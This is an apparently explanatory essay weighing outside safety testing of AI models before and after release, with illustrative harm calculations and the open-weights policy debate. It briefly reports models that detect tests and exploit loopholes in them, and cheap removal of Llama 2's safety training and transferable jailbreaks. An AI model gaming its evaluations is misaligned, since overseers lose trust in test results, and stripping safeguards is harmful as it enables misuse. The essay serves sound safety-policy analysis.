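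Testers are also less independent before publication. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Someone who tests through a public API may not need approval, but the company can close the account, and its terms may forbid some tests. Thinking Machines has announced grants for safety work on Tinker. These would help researchers who can't afford computing, but they would rely on the company for money as well as access.

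A developer could reduce this dependence by letting an outside body choose some of the testers and by promising in writing that they may publish their results after a short embargo. An embargo at this stage would serve its usual purpose of giving the developer time to fix the model before anyone downloads it.

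## Is outside testing worth more before release than after it?

Outside testers usually find more flaws after a release than before it, because there are more of them and they have more time. But before release, the developer can still fix the model for everyone or decide not to publish it. Whether testing before or after release prevents more harm depends mostly on who would exploit the flaw. A short calculation with hypothetical numbers illustrates how much this matters.

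### An illustrative comparison

If a model has one flaw, that flaw would cause some total amount of harm if nobody did anything about it. Testing before release prevents a share of that harm equal to the chance that testers find the flaw times the chance that the developer acts on the finding. Testing after release prevents a share equal to the chance that testers find the flaw, times the remedy's reach (the share of harmful use it affects), times the share of the harm still to come.

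Suppose early testers have a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw and the developer is certain to act. Early testing then averts 0.3 of the harm for any kind of model. Suppose late testers have a 0.9 chance, and 0.9 of the harm is still to come when they report the flaw. Their result depends on reach:

- If the model is API-served, the developer can fix it for nearly everyone, so reach might be 0.95. Late testing averts 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.77 of the harm.
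- If the model is open and its deployers are honest people who want the flaw fixed, reach might be 0.6. Late testing averts about 0.49.
- If the model is open and people misuse it deliberately, reach might be 0.05. Late testing averts about 0.04.

In every case, late testers are three times as likely as early testers to find the flaw, but against deliberate misuse of an open model they avert only about a seventh as much harm. With these numbers, late testing averts more harm than early testing whenever reach is above 0.37.

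The reach figures are guesses, but there is good reason for their order. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report, points out that harms the deployer doesn't want are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

A developer may also ignore some of what testers report. If it ignores half of the early findings, early testing averts only 0.15 of the harm. Late testing then averts more than three times as much for honest deployers who can protect themselves without the developer's help. Users of a model served through an API usually can't, so if the developer also ignores half of the late reports, the share of harm averted by late testing falls from 0.77 to 0.38. Against deliberate misuse, early testing still averts nearly four times as much harm as late testing, and it would avert more even if the developer acted on only one finding in seven.

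Developers may act on about half of what outside testers recommend. OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, although these concerned OpenAI's tests rather than flaws in the model.

### Counting each flaw once

Most developers will get both kinds of testing, but the shares of harm averted, 0.3 for early testing and 0.77 for late testing, can't be added because they sum to more than the total harm. If early testers find a flaw and the developer removes it, late testers can't prevent the same harm. Late testing should therefore get credit only for the harm it averts out of the 0.7 that early testing left.

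| Case | Early testing alone | Late testing alone | What late testing adds to early | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-served model | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Open model, honest deployers | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Open model, deliberate misuse | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

These figures assume that late testers are as likely to find a flaw early testers missed as any other flaw. Those flaws are probably harder to find, so the true credit should be a little lower. For example, if late testers would have found everything the early ones did, their chance of finding a missed flaw would be 0.86 instead of 0.9.

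Outsiders will test a popular open model after release whether or not the developer pays them, so a developer deciding what to spend on testing before release should count only what it adds to that later testing. It adds 0.07 for the API-served model, 0.15 for honest deployers and 0.29 for deliberate misuse.

The assumption that 0.9 of the harm is still to come favours late testing. CrowdStrike reported the fault in DeepSeek-R1's code ten months after the model's release. If people use a model steadily for three years and then drop it, a flaw found after ten months has 72% of its harm still to come. If they drop it after one year, only 17% remains, and late testing averts just 0.09 of the harm even among honest deployers. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that publishing a late finding would help people misuse the model.

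### Fixes that last

For deliberate misuse, early testing averts 0.3 of the harm only if the developer's response still works once people have the weights. Training the model to refuse more requests won't be enough. According to NTIA, removing the safety training from a version of Llama 2 cost less than $200 and did not make the model less capable. Casper and colleagues warn that an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a defence that withstands thousands of steps of further training.

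Suppose the developer responds to an early finding by strengthening refusals, and this prevents only a tenth of the misuse it was meant to stop. Early testing then averts 3% of the harm, slightly less than late testing, even though the developer learned about the danger before release.

To get close to the full benefit of early testing, a developer would have to withhold the weights, delay their release while defenders prepare, or retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge. Retraining has limits too, because a model that never learned dangerous material can still use it if someone supplies the documents, as Tse and colleagues note. Early testing therefore gives little protection against misuse if the developer has already decided to publish and will change only the model's refusals.

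Fixes for honest users are more likely to last, because those users have no reason to undo them. They may undo them by accident when they fine-tune the model, but the developer can warn them to retest it.

### The case for openness and the case for testing first

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that openness helps people outside the big companies examine AI and decide how it should behave. Developers regularly retire closed models, which makes experiments hard to repeat, and the models' safety filters can block legitimate research. With open weights, researchers can keep the same model and run it without the filters. People from groups that developers tend to overlook can also look for harms that the developers missed. Kapoor and colleagues add that publishing weights makes this scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it,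 and that some questions can't be answered without the training data.

They also hope that open models will make failures less uniform. One fault in a closed model can affect thousands of products that use it, whereas companies that customise open models may end up with different faults. Tse and colleagues worry instead that so many products are built on a few open models that those models' flaws spread widely. Both could be true, depending on how much each company changes the model and whether its changes affect the flaw.

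Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes a more political case. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by 2 August, and reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from restricting open models on safety grounds. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic. They also include Cisco and CrowdStrike, whose own tests had exposed weaknesses in open models.

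The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities. They also say defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI model's intrusion supports this last point. The SGNL (2026) reports that Hugging Face began investigating with open models before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own tests.

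Many of the signatories make, host or build on open models, so they have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. Their comparison with open-source software is also weaker for misuse than for ordinary faults, since people who use a model for fraud don't want it fixed.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, responded to the letter in its newsletter issue *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. It says open models are difficult to control and doubts that giving defenders the same models is enough, because attackers generally have the advantage. For example, an AI model might help scientists develop a vaccine after someone released a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready.

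The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues for testing models before release in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The paper says that open models have "no undo button" and proposes a tiered system in which models with stronger evidence of safety can be released more widely. Most models could still be fully open, but the most capable might go only to researchers whose identity and security the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. The think tank accepts that this could leave some models permanently closed to most of the world.

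The two sides disagree most clearly about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence, before the weights are released, that the developer can deal with the risks. They warn that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open models are safe.

Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if a remedy will then reach most of the people causing it, as with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. It is a much worse policy for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the demonstration could be an attack, and the attacker would still have the weights. The signatories could accept this and still generally support open models. They list red-teaming and rigorous evaluation among the benefits of openness, and their letter doesn't require developers to leave all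 of this testing until after release.

### More testers with full access

The early discovery rate of 0.3 may be too optimistic, since extensive early testing did not prevent the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Public weights also allow kinds of testing that an API doesn't. Thinking Machines says researchers needed to study open weights directly to learn how shallow trained refusals are. Early testing would miss any flaw that only a large crowd with full access could find.

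This is a strong argument for late testing when honest deployers can use the results. It is much weaker for deliberate misuse, because finding the flaw isn't the main obstacle to preventing harm. Even if late testers always found it, they would avert only 4.5% of the harm, compared with 4% before.

A developer can also use a staged release to let part of the crowd test the model earlier. If this raised the early discovery rate from 0.3 to 0.5, early testing would avert slightly more harm than late testing, even among honest deployers. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends publishing the weights only once no substantial harm has emerged "over a sufficient time period", but a developer still has to decide how long that is.

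### Better models and better methods

Testing a published model can make other models safer. NTIA expects developers to use outside audits to improve their next model, and other companies to learn which weaknesses to avoid. Some findings also help immediately. A jailbreak that researchers found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, whose developers could block it for all their users. The same finding could have a reach of 0.05 for the open model and 0.95 for a closed one.

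The calculation above ignores this benefit, so it undervalues late testing. But other developers can learn the same lessons from early findings if the testers are free to publish them. Improving the next open model also has a limited effect on misuse, because misusers can keep using the old one. If the new model would have made a certain kind of fraud 20% more damaging, making it safe prevents that extra 20%, but the fraud people already commit with the old model continues.

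Early test results can also become outdated as methods improve. A developer may correctly find that nobody can do much harm with a model today, but two years later someone may discover how to make the same weights far more capable. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of further training, combined with letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above its published results. Researchers don't yet understand this untapped ability in open models.

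Testers may also miss abilities that are already within reach. According to Tse and colleagues, models increasingly detect tests and exploit loopholes in them. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

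All this makes a clean early result less reassuring, but it doesn't make late testing any better at stopping misuse. If early testers had only a 0.1 chance of finding a dangerous ability, they would still avert more than twice as much harm as late testers, assuming the developer responded in a way that lasts. A sensible developer would leave a margin of safety for future methods. If a maliciously fine-tuned model comes close to a dangerous level today, the developer should assume that somebody will eventually get it to that level.

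Late testing can still warn the people who would deal with an attack. Hospitals can stock medicines, companies can keep offline backups, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures could raise reach against misuse well above 0.05. At 0.3, late testing would avert 0.24 of the harm, not far below the early figure. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Defenders may do better in cybersecurity, where they can patch their own software.

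### When similar models are already available

Finding a danger in one open model may prevent little harm if people can download another that is just as dangerous. Suppose a developer withholds its model and nine in ten would-be misusers use a rival's instead. Early testing then averts 0.03 of the expected harm instead of 0.3. Late testing loses value in the same proportion, so early testing is still worth more, but both are worth much less.

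This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing in six steps. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. They examined seven studies of misuse and found that only one fully covered every step.

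Their results varied by threat. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had free tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They saw substantial added risk from fake sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, others could then use the result with little skill, and many such models would run on a phone or laptop.

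Kapoor and colleagues expected these judgments to change as models improved. In 2024, they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 can now turn public Firefox fixes into working attacks, so a developer today could not rely on the 2024 assessment of cyber risk.

Small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, it would end up 63% higher. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) therefore says a company or regulator must begin by setting a stable limit on the total risk it will tolerate. Özcan and colleagues similarly criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against a "moving target".

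The marginal-risk objection is also much weaker when the flaw is specific to one model. If DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code for users who mention Tibet, other coding models don't protect the people who use R1. Testers who found this flaw before release would prevent harm even if R1 gave criminals no new abilities.

It is also weaker for a model well ahead of every other open one, because misusers have no equally good alternative. But that lead may not last. In August 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyberattack abilities, down from six to ten months in 2025. If a rival published an equally dangerous model three months later, and the harm would otherwise have been spread evenly over three years, withholding the first model would avert about 8% of it. Those three months could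 still matter a lot if defenders used them to repair their software, as trusted companies did when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

The developer would gain more by withholding a model if its rivals followed the same rules. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to agree on common thresholds, because one company can hold back a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. In August, the White House was reportedly planning to extend its framework for the most advanced models to open ones. That could put American developers under the same rules, but most of the leading open models are Chinese.

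### The cost of delay

Economists have studied a similar trade-off in ordinary software. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) points out that customers benefit from an early release because they can use the product sooner. Writing a patch costs about the same however many people install it, so a company with many customers has good reason to release a faulty product early and fix it later. In the journal version, a software monopolist even waits longer and removes more bugs before release than would be best for society.

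*Patching the Cloud* compares software that runs on customers' computers with software that the vendor runs for them. In its model, a vendor that runs the software itself does best by releasing it earlier and with more defects, even though it bears more of the cost of those defects. This result applies quite well to AI models. A developer that publishes its weights should test for longer before launch than one that keeps control by serving its model through an API. But economic models like this one cover faults that customers want repaired, and they assume that the vendor maximises its profit. A developer can't use them to work out how long to delay release when some of its users want to do harm.

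Some of the harm from delaying an AI model's release falls on people who would have used it well, including security teams that may have to defend themselves with something weaker. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what is lost by withholding a model. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of how much advanced open models contribute to the economy. The loss from a month's delay is therefore hard to estimate.

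Releasing too early is still harder to correct than releasing too late. A developer that waits too long can publish the weights later, and may be able to offer the model through an API in the meantime, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. This justifies waiting for a specific test to finish or for defenders to make a specific repair. Waiting indefinitely for proof of safety isn't justified, because no test can give that proof and the delay loses the benefits of release.

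### What to pay for early and what to leave to others

A developer can use the same calculation to set a budget. Suppose a flaw would cause $10 million of harm, and $500,000 of extra outside testing before release would raise the chance of finding it from 0.3 to 0.4. Outsiders will also test the model after release, so the developer can credit the extra spending only with preventing harm that this later testing would not prevent.

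For an API-served model, the extra early testing prevents about $230,000 of harm, which is less than it costs. For an open model with honest deployers, it prevents about $510,000 and roughly covers its cost. For an open model that people deliberately misuse, it prevents about $960,000, provided the developer acts on the findings and the fix lasts. These figures are illustrative, like the others, but they show why an open-weight developer shouldn't simply copy the testing budget of a company that hosts its own models.

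The developer should first pay outside specialists to test the worst that skilled people could do with the weights, and should let them fine-tune the model. It should decide beforehand which results would make it delay or cancel publication. Some of this work should begin before the main training run. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate at that stage how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They cite evidence that this difference grows with model size.

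Not every open model needs the full set of tests. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers should document how informative and how burdensome each evaluation is, so that people can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective ones. A developer might begin by removing the model's refusals and running existing tests of dangerous abilities. If the model scored far below older open models, the developer could reasonably stop there. If it scored close to a dangerous level or to the best open models, the developer should pay for the more expensive step of training it to do harm.

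It is probably also worth looking before release for serious faults that honest users are unlikely to notice, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice in a less common language. A few specialists can check the most likely uses, but the community can cover many more. A developer can leave most rare faults, most individual jailbreaks, and tests in unusual settings to the community after release.

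Kapoor and colleagues want open-weight developers to state which safety measures they have taken and which they expect deployers to take. A deployer that knows nobody has tested the model in Swahili, for example, can test it before offering a Swahili service.

After release, the developer should spend more on getting warnings and filters to deployers than on finding more flaws. In the honest-deployer case, raising the late discovery rate from 0.9 to 1 increases the harm averted from 0.49 to 0.54. Raising reach from 0.6 to 0.8 instead increases it to 0.65. The money could pay for a mailing list for deployers, tests they can run on their own versions, and staff to help hosting companies install filters.

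Developers may not spend this much unless somebody makes them, because they bear only part of the harm their models cause. Governments and charities can pay for some of the work that no developer has enough reason to fund. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in all, for projects that protect society against harm from AI. Once weights are public, grants like these are probably a better way to spend money on misuse than another jailbreak contest, because they can help the people an attacker would target.
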